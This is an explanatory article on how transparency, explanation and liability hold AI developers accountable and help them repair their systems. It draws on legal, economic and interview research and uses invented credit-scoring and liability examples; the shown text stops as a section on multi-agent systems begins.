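# How transparency and explanation make AI developers accountable and help them improve their systems

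## What accountability, transparency and explanation mean for AI systems

AI accountability concerns who has to answer for what an artificial intelligence system does, to whom, and with what consequences. These systems range from short formulas that score loan applications to the large language models behind chatbots. Each system usually has a developer, who builds it, and a deployer, who uses it on or for other people. A bank that buys a credit score from a software company and a hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays are both deployers.

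When an AI system makes a mistake or does harm, people ask for an explanation, which is an account of why the system produced an output, or why a failure happened, given to someone who needs to understand it. They ask for two different reasons. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes tracing a system's reasoning as a way to "diagnose the issue and assign responsibility". Engineers diagnose the issue, while courts, regulators and angry customers assign responsibility. An explanation that works very well for one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

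### Accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) traces it to William I of England, who in 1085 made landowners report their possessions to him. Now citizens call their rulers to account instead. Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, was writing about the European Union, but researchers on AI accountability have widely borrowed his definition.

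Under that definition, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify its conduct. The forum is the person or body it answers to, such as a court, a regulator, a customer or the public. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

Under this definition, a company doesn't become accountable by publishing a blog post about its safety work, because the post addresses nobody in particular and the company can say what it likes. The forum must also be able to ask follow-up questions. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, not that they happen every time, and he deliberately avoids the word "sanction". Many ombudsmen have no power to punish anyone but still get people their money back, and bad publicity can end a career without any court. Kun (2025) is stricter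 in *Can AI be Accountable?*: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Bovens's looser wording probably fits AI companies better, since lost customers and bad publicity, as well as fines, can hurt them.

For AI, *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as possible actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums. *No One to Blame* (2026) likewise describes several actors answering to several forums at once. Bovens had already identified two problems this causes in government. With "many hands", outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. With "many eyes", each forum applies its own criteria, so an actor can satisfy one forum and fail another. A hospital chatbot involves many hands: one company trains the language model, another connects it to a library of medical documents and writes its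 instructions, and the hospital decides which doctors use it and for what. Courts often deal with the problem of many hands by holding the organisation as a whole to account, so they don't have to work out which employee did what.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can itself be the actor held accountable. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think it can in a thin sense, because people can sanction a program by modifying or deleting it. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible agents. *Follow the Norm* (2026) raises the practical concern that users start treating AI systems as accountable persons as the systems become more humanlike. When deciding who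 should pay, or who should test more carefully next time, it makes more sense to look at the people and companies that chose to release the system, because the prospect of a fine can change what they choose next.

### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Transparency means giving people outside the team that built an AI system information about the system, its development or its use. Bovens treats it as only a precondition of accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. Transparency also does not determine who has to answer for what the system does. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent (a program that acts on someone's behalf) whose every action is visible but whose owner is unknown. A victim of fraud by such an agent could see everything it did and still have nobody to sue.

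*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to a task, such as testing a new version of a system, and backward-looking responsibility is a causal link to an outcome. Neither requires a forum, meaning someone to answer to, and an engineer can feel responsible for a bug that nobody else ever hears about. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) holds that accountability requires outside scrutiny, so answering only to oneself does not count. Accountability can also exist without responsibility. Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum for the view that people can owe an account of what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. On that view, a company cannot avoid accountability by blaming its model.

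Liability is a legal duty to pay for or put right a harm. A company can be liable without being accountable in Bovens's sense if it pays a settlement that closes the matter and nobody outside learns what went wrong. Liability and accountability differ most under no-fault liability, where the injured person does not have to show that the company was careless. According to the European Parliament's summary, the EU's new directive on defective products applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. The original proposal, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, called for no-fault liability to cover software too.

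Under a no-fault rule, carelessness is not at issue, so the company's conduct may never come up. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, calls liability without accountability "punishment without proof". That goes a little far, because the claimant normally still has to prove the defect and the damage.

### Five things called explanation

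An explanation is always of something and for somebody. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) gives a formal definition that specifies the thing to explain, the target group, the context and the goal. *GFGE* (2026) points out that recipients can also have different questions. One person may want a reason, another may want to know what would have happened if the facts had been different, and a third may want the general pattern. In debates about AI, "explanation" covers at least five things.

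| Kind of explanation | What it covers | Who gives it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System disclosure | The whole system: purpose, data, test results, known limits | Developer | Deployers, regulators, the public |
| Reasons for one decision | A single output about a single case | Deployer, often with the developer's tools | The person affected, or someone reviewing the case |
| Analysis of internals | The computations inside the model | The developer's researchers, or outsiders with access to the model | Mostly other engineers |
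| The model's stated reasoning | Text that a language model writes about how it reached an answer | Developer or deployer, by displaying the text | Users, and staff who monitor the model |
| Incident report | A failure, its causes and the changes made | The company that had the failure | Customers, regulators, other companies |

System disclosure often takes the form of a model card, a short document that a developer publishes along with a model. Model cards go out of date. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that a card describes the model at release, while the system people use may have changed since then through further training or new instructions. An incident report, which engineers also call a postmortem, by contrast describes something that happened. In the same review, the developer is responsible for the model card and the deploying organisation for the incident report. Developers also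 write incident reports when the failure is their own.

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single decision by stating what would have had to be different for the result to change. If the model is too complicated to read, engineers may instead compute an explanation after the fact (post hoc), such as a map of the pixels that most influenced how a program classified an image. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) separates explanations that come from the deciding process itself from "post-hoc rationalisation", where a second system observes the first from outside and produces a plausible account. It adds that most explanation tools in the machine-learning literature produce rationalisations.

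An explanation must above all be faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the output. An unfaithful explanation leads an engineer to repair the wrong part and a court to judge the wrong thing. A language model's stated reasoning can seem like a first-hand account because it comes from the same model as the answer, but the model generates it in much the same way as any other text. Researchers need experiments to determine whether it matches the computation behind the answer.

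Explanations of outputs also don't fully fit Bovens's definition, which is about the actor's conduct. A pixel map or a page of stated reasoning can account for an output, but not for the company's decisions, for example to release the system after two weeks of testing or to ignore complaints about it. To get an account of such decisions, a forum needs an incident report or answers from the people in charge.

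### The accountability path and the repair path

Kun describes how a forum holds the party responsible for an AI system to account. After someone hands the system a task, the forum asks for an explanation, the responsible party responds, and the two sides debate the response. The forum then judges and may impose a sanction. If the answers are thin, it can ask for more. Kun draws this process as a Markov chain, a diagram in which each step leads to the next only with some probability, so the process can break off before a sanction. If each of the four moves from request to response, debate, judgement and sanction had an 80 per cent chance of happening (an invented figure), only about 41 per cent of requests would end in a sanction, even if every one deserved it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). A better explanation improves the early moves but may not make the forum more likely to impose a sanction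 once it has judged.

A developer can use an explanation of a system's faults to repair it, even if no outsider sees the explanation. *EvalRx* (2026), a system for finding and fixing faults in large AI models, is a recent example. It first probes the model for failures and collects evidence about them. Next it states hypotheses about the cause and freezes them so that no one can change them later to fit the results. It tests the hypotheses statistically and repairs only what the evidence supports. Then it compares the repaired model with the unchanged one to look for regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. A version that passes goes through another audit, which is a structured test of a system or company against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders.

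An explanation can give engineers a hypothesis about why a system fails, but they still have to test it and fix the system. Suppose a program that detects pneumonia on X-rays does badly at a new hospital. A pixel map highlights one corner of the image, where the old hospital printed its tag. The tag may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. The old hospital had more pneumonia patients, so its tag was correlated with pneumonia. To test this, the engineers can paste the tag onto X-rays of healthy lungs and see whether the diagnosis changes to pneumonia. If it does, they can retrain the model on images without tags and try the new version at both hospitals.

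Holding developers accountable can lead them to improve an AI system at several points in the process. Kun adds a last step after the sanction, "updates" to the AI system, because accountability exists to improve future behaviour and punishment is only a tool for that. In his diagram, arrows also lead directly from the request and from the debate to the updates. Sometimes being asked is enough to prompt a change. Kun quotes Neyland's study of a video surveillance project, in which the developers took an ethics board's questions back to their team between meetings. Bovens describes a slower effect. The possibility of sanctions gives an organisation a reason to look for its own mistakes, and because the process is public, others in the same position learn what a forum expects of them and can adjust before anyone questions them.

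Accountability does not always lead to a repair. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from earlier work on public services: correcting the individual error, punishing those responsible, compensating the victim, and guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again. Only the guarantee requires a change to the system. A company can correct one decision, pay a fine and compensate the customer while its software keeps making the same mistake for other customers.

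### An invented example: the refused credit application

A software company builds a credit score and a bank uses it. The score gives 40 points for an income over 2,000 euros a month, 30 points for no missed payments and 30 points for an address in postcode group A. An applicant needs 60 points to get a loan. One applicant earns 1,900 euros a month, has missed no payments and lives in postcode group B. This applicant scores 30 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

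| Case | Income | Payments | Postcode | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The application as it stands | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | Refused |
| Same applicant, income just over 2,000 euros | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 | Approved |
| Same applicant, address in group A | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | Approved |

The lower two rows are counterfactual explanations, and both are faithful. The applicant learns from them that a raise of slightly more than 100 euros would be enough, which is useful, and that moving house would also be enough, which mostly isn't. But the bank chooses what to put in the letter, and "Your income was too low" is true but leaves out the postcode. Even with both explanations, the applicant still needs a way to check the bank's data (perhaps the income figure omits overtime), assurance that the rule will be the same in six months, and a person with the power to reconsider.

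A regulator would look at the postcode first, because two people with the same income and the same clean payment record can get different answers depending on where they live. Without the formula, the regulator could look for this effect by running an audit with matched pairs of test applications that differ only in the address. Applicants who earn over 2,000 euros and have missed no payments pass in either postcode group, with 100 points or 70. Applicants who meet neither condition fail in either group, with 30 points or none. The address decides the result only for people who meet exactly one of the other two conditions, so an audit with poorly chosen pairs could miss the effect completely. A regulator that has the formula can see at once where to look, but it would still need to know who lives in group B, whether the postcode predicts repayment, what the law says about using it, and whether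 it has the authority to order a change.

The developer already has the formula but may not have noticed what it does. Income carries the most points, so a model card could truthfully list it as the heaviest factor. But with a pass mark of 60, an applicant passes by meeting any two of the three conditions and fails by meeting only one, so all three have the same power over the result. The developer still lacks evidence about repayment. The postcode is a shortcut if it looked predictive only because one badly run branch in group B had recorded payments as missed when they weren't. The refusal can't show whether that happened, and because the bank made no loan, it will never find out whether this applicant would have repaid.

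Suppose the developer removes the postcode anyway and keeps the pass mark at 60. The applicant still scores 30 and is refused. The neighbour in group A with the same income and payment record, who used to pass with 60, is now refused too. This removes the unequal treatment but leaves nobody in group B better off. If the developer lowers the pass mark to 30 instead, both get their loans, but so does anyone who earns over 2,000 euros and has a history of missed payments. Comparing the new version with the old one would reveal these effects before release, but it wouldn't show which result is preferable. The regulator's judgement about what was wrong with the original score would help the developer decide.

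## When explanation should lead to accountability, in theory

The applicant in the credit example can't object to the postcode rule without knowing that it exists. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses disputes like this to argue for explanation. Its working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists looked at what explanations American law already requires from people who make decisions about others, and asked whether an AI system could provide them. They concluded that it usually could, and that for now it should have to wherever a human would.

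### What the law asks of an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that, for legal purposes, an explanation should let an observer work out how much a particular input influenced the result. It should answer at least one of these questions: What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar cases come out differently?

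Explaining takes time, so nobody owes an explanation for everything. Hospitals make newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but not experienced doctors, who make fewer mistakes and whose time costs more. People generally demand an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, knowing about a mistake would be useful (because somebody could pay compensation or decide better next time), and there is some reason to suspect one. Reasons for suspicion include a surgeon postponing an operation because of the phase of the moon, a self-driving car veering off an empty road, or a company director standing to profit from the decision.

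US civil cases follow much the same pattern. The claimant has to show an injury that a court can remedy and some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to offer an innocent explanation or concede. This is hard for people who suspect an algorithm, because the company holds most of the evidence. The law makes it easier in some areas, such as jobs and housing, where statistics showing that a process disproportionately shuts out one race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain. An audit of the credit score could produce such statistics if postcode group B were mostly one ethnic group.

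A company can often meet these demands without revealing how its model works inside. To find out whether race influenced a loan decision, an examiner can use matched pairs of applications, as in the postcode audit. If the decisions differ, that is enough for the law, though the company may still want to know whether bad data or a bad algorithm was the cause. The examiner can also measure an explanation's faithfulness by counting how often it correctly predicts what the system does when the inputs change slightly.

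But the developer must prepare for this by storing the data from each decision and choosing in advance the terms in which it will explain decisions. It must also collect sensitive information such as race, because otherwise nobody can check whether the system is using a proxy, a combination of other data that reveals race. A human witness can answer a question nobody anticipated, but with an AI system, the answer may depend on data the developer never collected.

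This kind of testing works better for a credit-scoring system than for a chatbot, because a chatbot takes in free text and so has no fixed list of factors to vary. Examiners can still change one name in a job application and run it again, but they first have to suspect that the name affects the result.

### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) reject the assumption behind many calls for transparency that people who can see a system will understand it and be able to govern it. When Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the system couldn't say exactly where the problem was. Published code, like model cards, goes out of date, and a company can answer a disclosure order with so many documents that nobody finds the one that matters. Ananny and Crawford want forums to examine the whole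 arrangement of people, institutions and software, not only the code.

The photo app is better evidence that explanation helps developers fix their systems than that it helps hold them accountable. The engineers needed to find the fault to fix it, but a court could decide without finding it that Google should have tested the app on more dark-skinned faces before releasing it.

Disclosure often works through shame, but Fox (2007) points out in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* that the shameless may not mind exposure. Fox distinguishes soft accountability, where an organisation has to answer for what it did, from hard accountability, where someone can also punish it or make it pay compensation. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, as an industry that has so far withstood calls for transparency.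 One reason is that hardly anyone can trace where information came from once it enters that market.

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) reply directly to Ananny and Crawford that transparency was never meant to govern. Like Bovens, they treat disclosure as only a first step. If nothing follows from it, they argue, accountability has failed, and the remedy is a stronger forum. *Transparent to whom* similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

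The reply concedes that publishing information may change nothing by itself. Complaining to officials can also fail if they lack information about the system. Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Busuioc and colleagues report that when victims challenged the system, officials said they couldn't access its inputs.

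### Who writes the explanation, and whom people blame

A company can release original material, such as minutes, test results or a dataset, and let outsiders interpret it, or it can keep the material to itself and describe it. Busuioc and colleagues, writing about the draft of the EU's AI Act, call these the logics of disclosure and communication. They think AI policy has drifted from disclosure to communication under the name of explainability. The company then decides what outsiders learn, and nobody checks whether its account is accurate. The explanation can even become an excuse for keeping the original secret. They accept that raw documents are hard to read, but lawyers, academics and journalists can read them for everyone else.

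The tests that Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe partly answer this objection. An outsider who can run the model can check the company's explanation of an output by changing the inputs, without trusting anybody. The objection is stronger against incident reports, because an outsider needs the company's emails and minutes to check them.

Explanations might also change who gets the blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) starts from T. M. Scanlon's view that people blame someone in response to that person's reasons for acting. A program that gives reasons after the fact may therefore seem to deserve blame. Counterfactual explanations could also make the people the program decides about seem blameworthy. An applicant who learns that another 100 euros a month would have secured the loan may seem to have been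 in control of the result. Deployers, who are closest to the harm, may also receive blame that belongs to developers. A developer could exploit these effects because it chooses which explanations people see.

Three of the four researchers who made this argument later tested part of it in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants. In one, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. Some got no explanation, some were told that Taylor lacked experience, and some were told that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

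The explanation about experience did not change the ratings compared with no explanation. The explanation about gender increased blame on the developer and the company using the system, but not on the AI system. In a second study, with 406 people, a hospital's system classed Taylor's heart attack symptoms as non-critical. Blame on the developer again depended most on whether the explanation was discriminatory, while blame on the hospital depended more on whether she died.

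So the explanations didn't turn the machine into a scapegoat, at least in short written stories. Nobody rated how much blame Taylor deserved, so the worry about applicants remains untested. The results give companies a reason to prefer bland explanations, because the frank admission of discrimination counted against the developer and "not enough experience" didn't.

### Checking the procedure instead

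*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes relying less on the company's account and verifying its procedure. Before making any decisions, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, like a sealed digital envelope whose contents it can't swap later without detection. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows the sealed rule produced the result but doesn't reveal the rule.

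Doshi-Velez and colleagues regard such guarantees as the gold standard where they are available. People already trust encryption because of proofs, and lotteries because of their procedures. But someone first has to state the problem completely in formal terms, which is impossible in most cases. In the credit example, the bank could prove that it applied the same 60-point rule to every applicant, and the proof would be valid even with the postcode still in the rule. Requiring such a proof would expose a bank that secretly made exceptions for its friends, but it would reveal a bad rule only if someone had already expressed the objection to it mathematically.

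### What a regulator should ask about

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask which explanation a regulator should demand if it can't take in the whole model. In their main example, a lender builds a credit score from hundreds of variables. The regulator wants something slightly different from what the lender wants, for instance a smaller gap in approvals between ethnic groups. The regulator sees only a summary of the model, a linear regression that gives each of a few variables a fixed weight and matches the real scores as closely as possible. The regulator first decides which weights the summary must have, and the lender then picks the most accurate model that meets this requirement.

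In the solution, the lender complies on everything the summary covers and does what it prefers on the rest. Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring manager who scores applicants on whether they have a college degree and gaps in their CV. If the company asks only about degrees, the manager can penalise gaps as heavily as he likes. If gaps are more common among women, the scores can still put women at a disadvantage without the summary showing it.

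The regulator could instead ban every model that is too complicated to read. It would then control the whole score, but the score would be less accurate, and the regulator wants accuracy too. Call the lender's ideal score L and the regulator's ideal score R. Blattner and colleagues prove that when the two sides want different scores, allowing complex models and regulating the summary is better for the regulator exactly when

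error in summarising (L − R) < error in summarising R

where both errors are mean squared errors. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the regulator fails to catch. The right side is what it loses by forcing the score to be simple. A ban therefore makes sense if the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if a simple score would be nearly as good anyway. If the two sides agree on the right score for each person and only care about different groups of people, a sufficiently flexible model suits both and the regulator has nothing to correct.

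The left side of the inequality also shows that the regulator does better to ask about the variables that account for L − R, its disagreement with the lender. Many explanation tools instead pick the variables that account for most of the model's behaviour. If the regulator is worried about gaps between ethnic groups, it should ask about the variables that best predict an applicant's ethnic group, even if they have little effect on the score overall.

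Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables. Both the simple models and the explanations used five variables, and the hypothetical lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 per cent.

| What the lender may use | Approval gap in favour of the majority (percentage points) | Prediction error |
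|---|---|---|
| Any model, no explanation | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Only a five-variable model | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Any model, with a general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Any model, with an explanation aimed at the gap | about 0 | 0.1031 |

Even when the regulator itself designed the five-variable model, the gap was 1.0 points and the error rose to 0.1142. In a second test, the regulator worried about losses in a recession, and targeting the explanation hardly helped. The error in the recession was 0.1555 with the targeted explanation and 0.1564 with the general one. Both results were still better than those of the simple models.

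In their 2022 paper on blame, Lima and colleagues recommend that designers prefer readable models to explanations computed afterwards, because readable models keep the designers' own role visible. The credit card example counts against this recommendation, since the readable model would have produced a larger gap between groups and worse predictions.

The regulator in this theoretical model has two big advantages, however. It knows which harms to look for, and it gets a summary computed honestly from the model the lender uses. Banking regulators have long experience of what lenders do wrong, but the list of possible harms is much longer for a general-purpose chatbot. A regulator that asks about the wrong ones will get reassuring answers even if the chatbot is harmful in other ways.

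### Silence as bad news

Companies may also disclose information voluntarily. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers who think carefully will take a company's silence as bad news, which pushes companies to disclose.

Suppose the quality of companies' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it for free, and customers pay what they think a product is worth. If every company keeps quiet, customers assume the average, 50. A company at 80 loses out, so it publishes its figure, and so does every other company above 50. Customers now know that a silent company is somewhere between 0 and 50, and they assume 25. That gives every company above 25 a reason to publish. Customers' estimate for the silent companies then drops to 12.5, and the process repeats until only the worst company has nothing to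 gain by publishing.

If publishing costs 10, the process stops earlier. When all companies below some threshold stay silent, customers value a silent company at half the threshold. A company at exactly 20 does equally well by publishing (20 − 10 = 10) or staying silent (20 ÷ 2 = 10), so the bottom fifth of companies stay silent and the rest publish. The threshold is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 no company has a reason to publish.

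AI companies' actual transparency scores fall well short of this prediction, and several of its assumptions look doubtful for them. A developer may not know how good its model is, such as how often the model will fail in a hospital where it hasn't been tested. Customers then can't tell whether a silent developer lacks the information or is hiding it. They also can't rely on a flattering figure that nobody has checked. And customers who don't know that a safety test exists won't notice when a company leaves out the results, so they won't hold the omission against it.

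Treating quality as a single number from 0 to 100 is also a large simplification. An AI system has hundreds of qualities, and a company that publishes its ten best results can look very open. The people who most want an answer often aren't customers, either. The refused loan applicant didn't choose the company that built the score and can't switch to another.

Finally, publishing may cost far more than the time it takes to write a report, because claimants can use the report in court.

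### What a frank account costs the developer

The figures in this example are invented. A developer knows of a fault in its system that will injure a customer unless it makes a repair costing 200,000 euros. If the injury happens and a court holds the developer liable, the developer pays 2 million euros. Assume that the developer cares only about its expected cost, which without the repair is 2 million euros times the chance of liability.

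At a 5 per cent chance of liability, the expected cost is 100,000 euros, so the developer saves money by leaving the fault in. At 15 per cent it is 300,000 euros, and the repair is cheaper. At 10 per cent, both options cost 200,000 euros. Explanations that help victims win in court therefore lead to a repair only if they raise the chance of liability from below 10 per cent to above it. An increase from 1 to 8 per cent, or from 15 to 60, matters a great deal to the victim but doesn't change what the developer does.

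Now suppose the injury has already happened and the developer is deciding whether to publish a frank incident report. If it says nothing, the victim has little evidence and the chance of liability is 5 per cent. The report would supply the missing evidence and raise the chance to 15 per cent. In the last row of the table, the court counts silence against the developer.

| What the developer does | Chance of liability | Expected cost |
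|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, with no penalty for silence | 5% | 100,000 euros |
| Publishes a frank report | 15% | 300,000 euros |
| Stays silent, and the court counts this against it | 40% | 800,000 euros |

Honesty costs the developer 200,000 euros if there is no penalty, but saves it 500,000 euros if there is one. The penalty also affects whether the developer makes the repair before anyone is injured. A developer that plans to keep quiet expects to pay 100,000 euros and skips the repair, while one that knows it will have to publish expects to pay 300,000 euros and makes it. The repair prevents the injury, so the court never has to apply the penalty.

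Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention that when information is missing, courts can already draw inferences against the party that could have provided it, or impose liability for unreasonable record-keeping. The EU's new directive on defective products also lets courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence it should have disclosed.

A penalty of this size won't make developers disclose the worst cases, though. If the truth is so bad that a frank report would raise the chance of liability to 70 per cent, the developer will still keep quiet and accept the 40 per cent chance. A developer may also publish something vague, hoping to keep the chance at 5 per cent and avoid the penalty. The court then has to recognise that the report is vague, which is difficult if only the company knows what happened.

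### Managing without explanations

Strict (no-fault) liability would avoid much of this, because the company's reasons for its actions are irrelevant. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, American product law uses it to make manufacturers inspect and test their products, since they have the resources and expertise. Suppose that in the invented example the chance of liability rises to 60 per cent because victims no longer have to prove carelessness. The expected cost is now 1.2 million euros, so the developer makes the repair without anyone asking for an explanation. The developer also risks less by being frank, because an admission that managers ignored a warning no longer decides the case, although a report can still help the victim prove the defect.

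Strict liability works less well on companies that can't pay. A start-up with 300,000 euros in the bank can't lose more than that, so a 60 per cent chance of liability costs it on average only 180,000 euros, which is less than the cost of the repair.

A regulator could also measure outcomes and ignore the reasons for them, for example by comparing accident rates, or the approval rates of men and women with similar finances. Some kinds of discrimination appear only in such statistics. But as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, the regulator has to be able to define the bad outcome precisely and accept that some will happen before it can act, and statistics can't show who was at fault in a particular case. Blattner and colleagues add that fines for bad outcomes punish bad luck as well as bad choices. A bank with many unpaid loans may have been reckless in its choice of credit score, or it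 may have been hit by a recession. If it fears a fine either way, it may refuse people who would have repaid.

Neither approach identifies what needs repair. In the earlier example of the pneumonia program, the developer could learn from a lawsuit or an error rate that its program does badly at the new hospital, but not that the cause is the old hospital's tag in the corner of the X-rays. Defenders of strict liability can rightly answer that a developer facing a bill for 2 million euros has every reason to find the tag, and that its engineers can do this in private. But another company whose program relies on the same kind of tag learns only that a competitor lost a case, or nothing if the competitor settles quietly.

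## What developers and users say in interviews and surveys

Developers who have explanation tools mostly use them internally. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reported the first interviews on this, with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams didn't use explanation tools yet, and they described what they would want from such tools. The other 30 or so had seen the tools in use. Most of their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI.

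### Explanations for engineers

Most of the data scientists without tools struggled with debugging and wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs. They also wanted warnings when new data drifted away from the training data. For accountability, they wanted reasons to give customers who complained and evidence for the internal audits that banks run on their models.

Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations that organisations had put into practice. Engineers received the explanation in five of them, and loan officers, insurance analysts or content moderators in the other three. The most common kind of explanation was a score for how much each input contributed to a result, for instance that age accounted for 55 per cent of a loan decision. The company behind that example hoped to show applicants such figures eventually.

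Another company analysed videos of drivers' faces. Its engineers used pixel maps to check a program for detecting raised cheeks, and found that it relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. This is the same kind of shortcut as the hospital tag on the X-rays. The engineers could spot it by looking at a few videos, but they couldn't check 100 million frames this way, and averaging the maps produced nothing meaningful.

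One insurer tried to explain each driver's premium by identifying the past customers who had most influenced it, but the calculation took too long and often picked out the same few very unusual drivers for everybody. Other organisations wanted human experts to check explanations before outsiders saw them, and three raised the risk that explanations would leak private data.

Interviews like these are good evidence of habits and obstacles, but they can't show whether an explanation was faithful or whether the system improved. The engineers found the pixel maps useful, but nobody compared their repairs with repairs made without the maps. Separate experiments have measured how well people find faults. The organisations also tended to judge explanations by whether they matched what human experts expected. This is risky because a faithful explanation of a faulty model ought to look strange, so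 a company that chooses the method with the most sensible-looking results may choose one that hides the fault.

### Doubts about the tools, and who asks for them

For the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven more. They looked for builders who already worked on transparency. According to Mozilla's press release (2023), the builders ranked accuracy and reaching the system's goals first among 12 reasons for doing this work, far above legal compliance. Compliance with ethical guidelines came 11th. One builder said that management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory.

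Of the 19 people who answered the question about trust in explanation tools, 12 distrusted the results outright and seven were sceptical or unsure. Some said the tools produced misleading or wrong explanations. Others said that the experts who received explanations often didn't admit when they failed to understand them, so the developers never learned what to improve. Nineteen answers are far too few to estimate how common distrust is among developers. Distrust also doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong, but it does make engineers less likely to act on them.

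Builders gave clients reports on past decisions and breakdowns by factor. When Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked what builders gave to people affected by a decision, the one answer they got was that those people generally can't debug the system. But someone refused a loan mostly wants to know whether the refusal was right and how to challenge it, not to debug the credit score. None of the 26 people in this part of the survey described giving anything to regulators, journalists or campaign groups. Some builders had a reasonable excuse. A fraud detection team, for example, didn't want to teach fraudsters how it caught them.

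The low rank of legal compliance may reflect the date and the mix of industries. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025, most of them in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet before anything else mattered. A consultant who certifies AI systems said a system without explainability wouldn't get approval. In Asia, by contrast, a participant who described the rules as weak said of regulators, "I don't really get the questions." This fits Bovens's emphasis on the forum, since the banks seem to prepare explanations where somebody with power over them asks questions.

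An explanation that satisfies a data scientist may not make sense to a colleague in another department. One participant in the finance study showed a business team charts of how much each factor had contributed to a credit score. The team was used to formulas with a fixed weight for each factor and couldn't read the charts, so the participant had to sort the factors by hand into those that raised the score, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect. Another participant used a language model to put the figures into plain words. This is quicker, but the text can sound convincing even when it has little to do with the original calculation, so someone has to keep checking it.

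Some developers manage without explanation tools. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about the software that recommends articles. None of the organisations reported using explanation algorithms. When recommendations looked odd, engineers picked a few readers and checked what they had read before.

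Three of the organisations had internal dashboards that helped editors see what the software was doing, so editors could hold developers to account within the company. One engineer described a system that had linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, which the editors thought might be inappropriate. They could object once they saw the two articles together, without knowing how the system had linked them. Another participant valued dashboards as evidence in internal arguments: "I can show you that, in fact, we are not doing what you asked."

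Readers were told much less. One product manager summed up the newsroom's attitude to explaining recommendations as "don't poke the bear", because explanations might invite complaints. An engineer doubted that readers cared, since only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. This is weak evidence of indifference, because readers may not know there is anything to ask about.

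### The catch-22 in multi-agent systems

Developers now often connect several language models into one multi-agent system. One model might plan a task, another look up information and a third write the answer, and an early mistake can spread to all the later steps. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built these systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, and the other five were designers, product managers or similar. The researchers recorded nine hours of interviews, sorted what they heard into 89 codes and grouped the codes into broader themes.

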